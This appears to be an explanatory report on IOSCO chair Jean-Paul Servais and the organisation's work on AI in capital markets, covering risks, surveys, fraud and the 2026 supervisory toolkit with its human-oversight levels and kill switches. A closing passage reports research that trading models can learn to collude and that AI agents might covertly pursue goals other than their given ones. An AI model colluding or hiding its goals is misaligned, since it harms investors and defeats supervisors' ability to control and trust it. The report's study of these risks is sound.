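Judging regulators by outcomes is also difficult in practice, because someone has to measure the outcomes. IOSCO's crypto review mostly checked which rules were in force, and the reviewers thought it was too early to say how well the different approaches worked.

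## How did AI come onto his agenda, and what does he say about it?

IOSCO was working on AI before Servais became its chair. In September 2021, when he was a vice-chair of the Board, it issued six measures for asset managers and for market intermediaries, such as brokers, that use AI or machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). A later summary from IOSCO (2024) condenses them into four things a firm should have:

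- governance and controls over how it develops, tests, uses and monitors its systems
- staff who know enough to run the systems and to challenge their results
- a testing process that can catch problems before full deployment
- suitable disclosure to investors, regulators and others with a stake

A regulator would want much the same for any trading software, which helps explain why Servais could still call these principles "highly relevant" in 2025. But IOSCO wrote them for simpler systems. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, recalled on a podcast from IA (2026), a trade body for British investment managers, that much of the AI in financial firms in 2021 was in the back office. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the measures came out, and people with no technical training began using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

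### The AI Working Group and the Paris speech

In 2024 the Board agreed to set up an AI Working Group inside the Fintech Task Force, which has run IOSCO's work on financial technology since March 2022. Valerie Szczepanik of the SEC led the group. The resulting consultation report, IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), lists the other members as staff from 17 authorities, including ESMA but not Belgium's FSMA. As chair of the Board, Servais had a say in creating the group, but he probably had much less say in drafting the report.

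He presented the group on 22 May 2024 in Paris, at a round table on AI in finance that the OECD and the FSB organised. He sorted the risks into two levels. Micro risks affect particular firms and their clients, and include models that nobody can explain, biased data, unreliable results, conflicts of interest, and fraud that AI makes easier. Macro risks affect the market as a whole. Servais named the dominance of a few AI providers, and herding, where many firms act alike because they rely on the same datasets, base models or data suppliers.

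A firm can manage its micro risks well and still add to a macro one. Suppose twenty funds hold shares in the same bank and use the same model to interpret company news, and the bank publishes poor results. Twenty human analysts would probably disagree, so some funds would sell, some would wait and a few might buy at the lower price. The shared model could recommend that all twenty sell within seconds. With few buyers left, each sale pushes the price down further, and if the model treats a falling price as another warning, it recommends more selling. The shares could crash on fairly ordinary bad news even if every fund had tested its model properly.

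Herding of this kind predates modern AI. IOSCO's consultation report quotes a Bank for International Settlements paper that links early rule-based trading programs to the 1987 US stock market crash. The newer worry is that a few suppliers now provide models and data to much of the industry.

Servais also said in Paris that IOSCO's Financial Stability Expert Group would raise such questions with the FSB. He wanted regulators to respond together to limit regulatory arbitrage, and promised a public report early the next year.

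### The consultation report of March 2025

IOSCO published the report on 12 March 2025, more or less on time. It had gathered its evidence from regulators, industry and outside experts:

| Method | Date | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of Fintech Task Force members | May–June 2024 | 24 of 33 regulators |
| Survey of self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that police their own members | May–June 2024 | Six organisations from five jurisdictions |
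| Industry survey through IOSCO's affiliate members | September–October 2024 | 184 respondents |
| Four round tables in Europe, North America and Asia | May–November 2024 | Financial and technology firms, investor advocates, academics |

This is a broad range of people but not a representative sample. Some trade associations passed the industry survey on to their members, and firms already interested in AI were presumably more likely to answer. The surveys also recorded which risks people worried about, not how often something had gone wrong.

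IOSCO found that firms increasingly used AI to support decisions in automated investment advice, algorithmic trading, investment research and sentiment analysis (estimating investors' mood from news or social media). They also used it to detect money laundering. They were more cautious with the newest systems, which they mostly used or considered using for internal tasks, communications and risk management.

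Malicious use was the most prominent worry. Regulators and industry both ranked cyberattacks, fraud, market manipulation and deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video) among their main concerns. The consultation report cites some harder evidence for this risk than for others. In an experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission, participants put 22% more money into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. A US government alert described criminals who had opened accounts with false identities, apparently made with generative AI, and used the accounts to launder money.

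The other commonly cited risks fell into three groups:

- **Models and data.** Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can give convincing but false answers, known as hallucinations. Models also learn from past data, which may contain few financial crises, so they can fail when markets behave unusually.
- **Concentration.** Many firms may depend on a handful of cloud companies, data suppliers and model developers, most of which IOSCO's members do not directly regulate.
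- **People working with AI.** Staff may trust a fluent answer too readily, lose skills they no longer practise, or blame the system when something goes wrong.

Some market participants objected to the concern about herding because they thought firms would use sufficiently different models and data, and for different purposes. IOSCO accepted that it lacked the data to settle the question. It had been unable to get a clear picture even of which types of model financial firms were using. The objection is reasonable for normal trading, because two firms can give the same model different instructions and get different trades. It is weaker for a crisis, when models that learned from the same history may all misjudge the same unfamiliar event.

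Some firms also cautioned against banning AI tools outright, since employees might then work on personal devices, where the firm has less control over client data. Several had instead set up closed environments where staff could experiment safely. IOSCO's later guidance is compatible with this approach because it lets firms choose their tools and focuses on how they control them.

When the consultation report was published, Servais said in general terms that regulators should keep working together so that innovation did not compromise investor protection, market integrity or financial stability (IOSCO, 2025). The report contained no recommendations, and IOSCO was to decide in a second phase whether to write any.

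### AI as an opportunity for supervisors

Servais spoke about AI more often after that. At a conference in Qatar on 15 May 2025, Servais (2025) described generative AI as a significant leap in complexity, scale and risk, because it can produce financial advice and imitate a human adviser in real time. He listed four concerns from IOSCO's work: opaque models, hallucination, concentration and gaps in governance. He repeated the list almost word for word in Paris four months later.

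Servais (2025) gave his fullest statement on AI in *Supervision in the Age of AI*, a speech in Dubrovnik on 2 September that was mainly about regulators' own use of AI. He called himself a big proponent of suptech and said that AI was an opportunity for financial supervision, not a threat. His examples were the FSMA's tools for annual reports and fraudulent credit offers. In his view, AI lets supervisors anticipate problems instead of reacting to them.

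He also spoke about the risks, asking how supervisors can trust a model if nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions. He said a system that learns from old decisions may repeat their biases, for example in credit scoring or fraud detection, and that supervisory data is often sensitive. Finally, he warned that supervisors might rely on AI so much that they sidelined human judgment and experience.

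Servais proposed dealing with opacity by building systems that people can understand. This is hard to reconcile with IOSCO's consultation report, which described it as difficult or impossible to explain how a large language model produces a given output. The FSMA's tool for annual reports uses such models. Supervisors can still check the passages a model flags, so the tool may be useful without being explainable, but that is a different safeguard from the one he proposed.

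He wanted authorities to hire and train specialists, cooperate across borders and take the lead in defining ethical principles for AI in finance. He left open whether this required new rules or only applying existing ones. IOSCO usually takes this position because its members do both.

In both September speeches he said that 90% of European financial entities had integrated AI to some extent and that 72% planned to invest more in generative AI. He attributed the figures only to "a recent study". The footnotes lead to EY, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. "To some extent" could cover anything from a trading system to a tool that summarises meetings. In *IOSCO Priorities in 2026*, a speech for a Harvard training programme that December, Servais (2025) said more cautiously that most financial institutions now used AI tools.

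### Fraud and the online platforms

Servais came to speak regularly about AI-driven fraud against ordinary investors. In his *Keynote speech on international work*, given in Paris on 25 September 2025, he said that criminals were increasingly using AI to devise such schemes and using large online platforms and social media to spread them. He had just discussed the problem in New York with Queen Máxima of the Netherlands, the UN's advocate for financial health.

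He described investors' critical judgment as their best shield, and said that people who use AI need to understand how its algorithms work. That is a lot to expect of the public, since he had told supervisors three weeks earlier that many AI models were black boxes, and a pensioner looking at a deepfake of a famous investor is in a worse position than a supervisor. The Ontario experiment also suggests that AI makes scams more persuasive.

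Servais added that education could not be enough. He said regulators were jointly engaging with the large platforms to get them to use their algorithms in the service of consumers and investors. A platform's algorithm determines which posts and advertisements people see, so it can spread a scam to millions or stop it early. But he spoke of engagement and collaboration, without specifying a legal duty, a deadline or a penalty. IOSCO cannot impose any of these, and platforms that earn money from advertising have mixed incentives.

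IOSCO has achieved more where it can act without the platforms. In 2025 it launched I-SCAN, a public database of regulators' warnings about fraud and unlicensed firms. In March 2026 it and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started a TechSprint, an event at which teams develop software for a particular problem. *Beyond the "Frankenstein Fraud"* (Majewski, 2026) presented the TechSprint as a move from debating AI-enabled fraud to building technical defences against it. Also in March, Servais told The Eurofi Magazine that he was concerned about biased algorithms in automated investment advice, a risk to investors even when the firm is honest.

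### The supervisory toolkit of May 2026

The second phase produced the *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, which IOSCO published on 25 May 2026. It is for regulators, not firms, and like IOSCO's other guidance it is not binding. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes three layers in the toolkit.

The top layer covers the main areas of risk, such as governance, unreliable models, disclosure, effects on markets and cybersecurity, to help a regulator with few staff decide where to look.

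The toolkit then lists questions for inspections and meetings with firms, covering governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. According to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026), the toolkit recommends that regulators consider requiring firms to tell clients about AI that affects their outcomes. It also provides for inventories of a firm's AI systems, logs of what those systems produce, evidence that the data are good enough to prevent bias, and plans for when an AI system breaks down.

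The remaining layer consists of indicators for tracking the spread of AI and ways to collect them, including surveys and on-site inspections. Nathanail told IA that these should build up a picture of whole markets as well as single firms. According to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), the toolkit is also meant to help supervisors monitor dependence on AI providers. It contains no answer yet to the firms that dismissed herding in 2025, but IOSCO may eventually be able to give one if enough authorities collect comparable figures.

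#### AI that acts on its own

The toolkit applies to everything from older machine learning to agentic AI, which plans and acts with little human intervention. A chatbot may recommend a trade, whereas an agent could research it, place the order and record it. The supervisor then has to find out where in that process a person can intervene.

In *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, the software company ipushpull lists four levels of human oversight in the toolkit. At the first level, a person decides everything. At the second, the AI acts but a person approves each important step. At the third, the AI runs the process while a person watches and can step in. At the fourth, the AI acts without anyone reviewing it in real time. ipushpull sells a product built around the same four levels, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but the scale is a practical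 way to ask a firm what its "human oversight" consists of.

Nathanail said that supervisors would always expect a human somewhere in the chain, and that firms must be able to shut an AI system down. Markets already have comparable tools in kill switches, which stop a trading program, and circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move. Expecting a human in the chain is sensible, but it only helps if that person has the time and knowledge to disagree with the system. IOSCO had warned in 2025 that people tend to defer to automated systems and that human oversight can fail.

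Some investment firms would like AI developers to share responsibility for what goes wrong. When the podcast's host put this to Nathanail, she rejected it. She argued that a firm decides which data an AI system can access and how to use its answers, so the firm, its board and its senior managers remain accountable, just as an asset manager does when it hires an outside valuer. This means supervisors always have a regulated company to hold responsible. The firms still have a point, since they can't inspect a developer's training data or prevent it from changing the model. The toolkit's questions about suppliers may help firms demand better contracts, but most securities regulators still have no authority over the developers themselves.

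Servais's contribution to the launch was a short statement in the press release, which Mondo Visione reprinted as *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). He said supervisors needed practical and proportionate tools to assess emerging risks while supporting innovation.

#### The warning about cyberattacks

In the same release, IOSCO warned that recent advances in AI could increase the speed, scope and scale of existing methods of cyberattack. It told market participants to find and fix their weaknesses promptly, and said it was examining how its AI work should account for the need for more continuous checks and repairs.

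The release did not name a particular AI system. On the podcast, the host brought up Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had caused shock because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands. In March 2025 IOSCO had discussed AI and cybersecurity at some length but left a full treatment to technical bodies. Fourteen months later it considered the matter urgent enough to address the whole industry, though only in a paragraph of a press release.

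### Developments since June 2026

On 18 June 2026 IOSCO published a report on suptech, based on a survey of 49 jurisdictions. According to the announcement in Disruption Banking (2026), authorities regard AI, access to data and cloud computing as critical to these tools. They have made the most progress in protecting consumers and investors and in supervising capital markets. IOSCO has also created a forum where members can compare experiences and perhaps develop some of the technology together, much as Servais had proposed in Dubrovnik.

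IOSCO's next step on firms' use of AI is a review of industry practice in governance, disclosure and record-keeping, for which a survey closed on 26 June. In October the FSB published 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Servais's latest public comment on AI appears to be his May statement on the toolkit.

### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

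Servais did not mention humans losing control of AI, or AI causing a catastrophe, in his five speeches between May 2024 and December 2025 or in his 2026 interview with The Eurofi Magazine. He may have done so elsewhere. He came closest in Dubrovnik, when he warned supervisors against sidelining human judgment, but he was referring to people trusting a machine too much rather than a machine acting against their wishes.

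IOSCO's consultation report went further, in a short passage on "collusive" and "scheming" behaviour. Preliminary research had found that several trading models could learn to collude for higher profits even if nobody intended it. Other research suggested that AI agents might covertly pursue goals other than those they had been given. The footnote for the second claim cites a 2020 paper on deep learning and financial stability, apparently by mistake.

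IOSCO judged both risks worth further study but theoretical at the time, because it had found no evidence of complex AI systems trading at scale. That finding covers how firms were using AI in 2024, not what the systems would do if firms let them trade, so it could go out of date quickly. Asked in 2026 how to supervise black boxes that make decisions, Nathanail said she wasn't sure that anyone had quite found the solution, and that society had not fully solved the same problem with human beings either.
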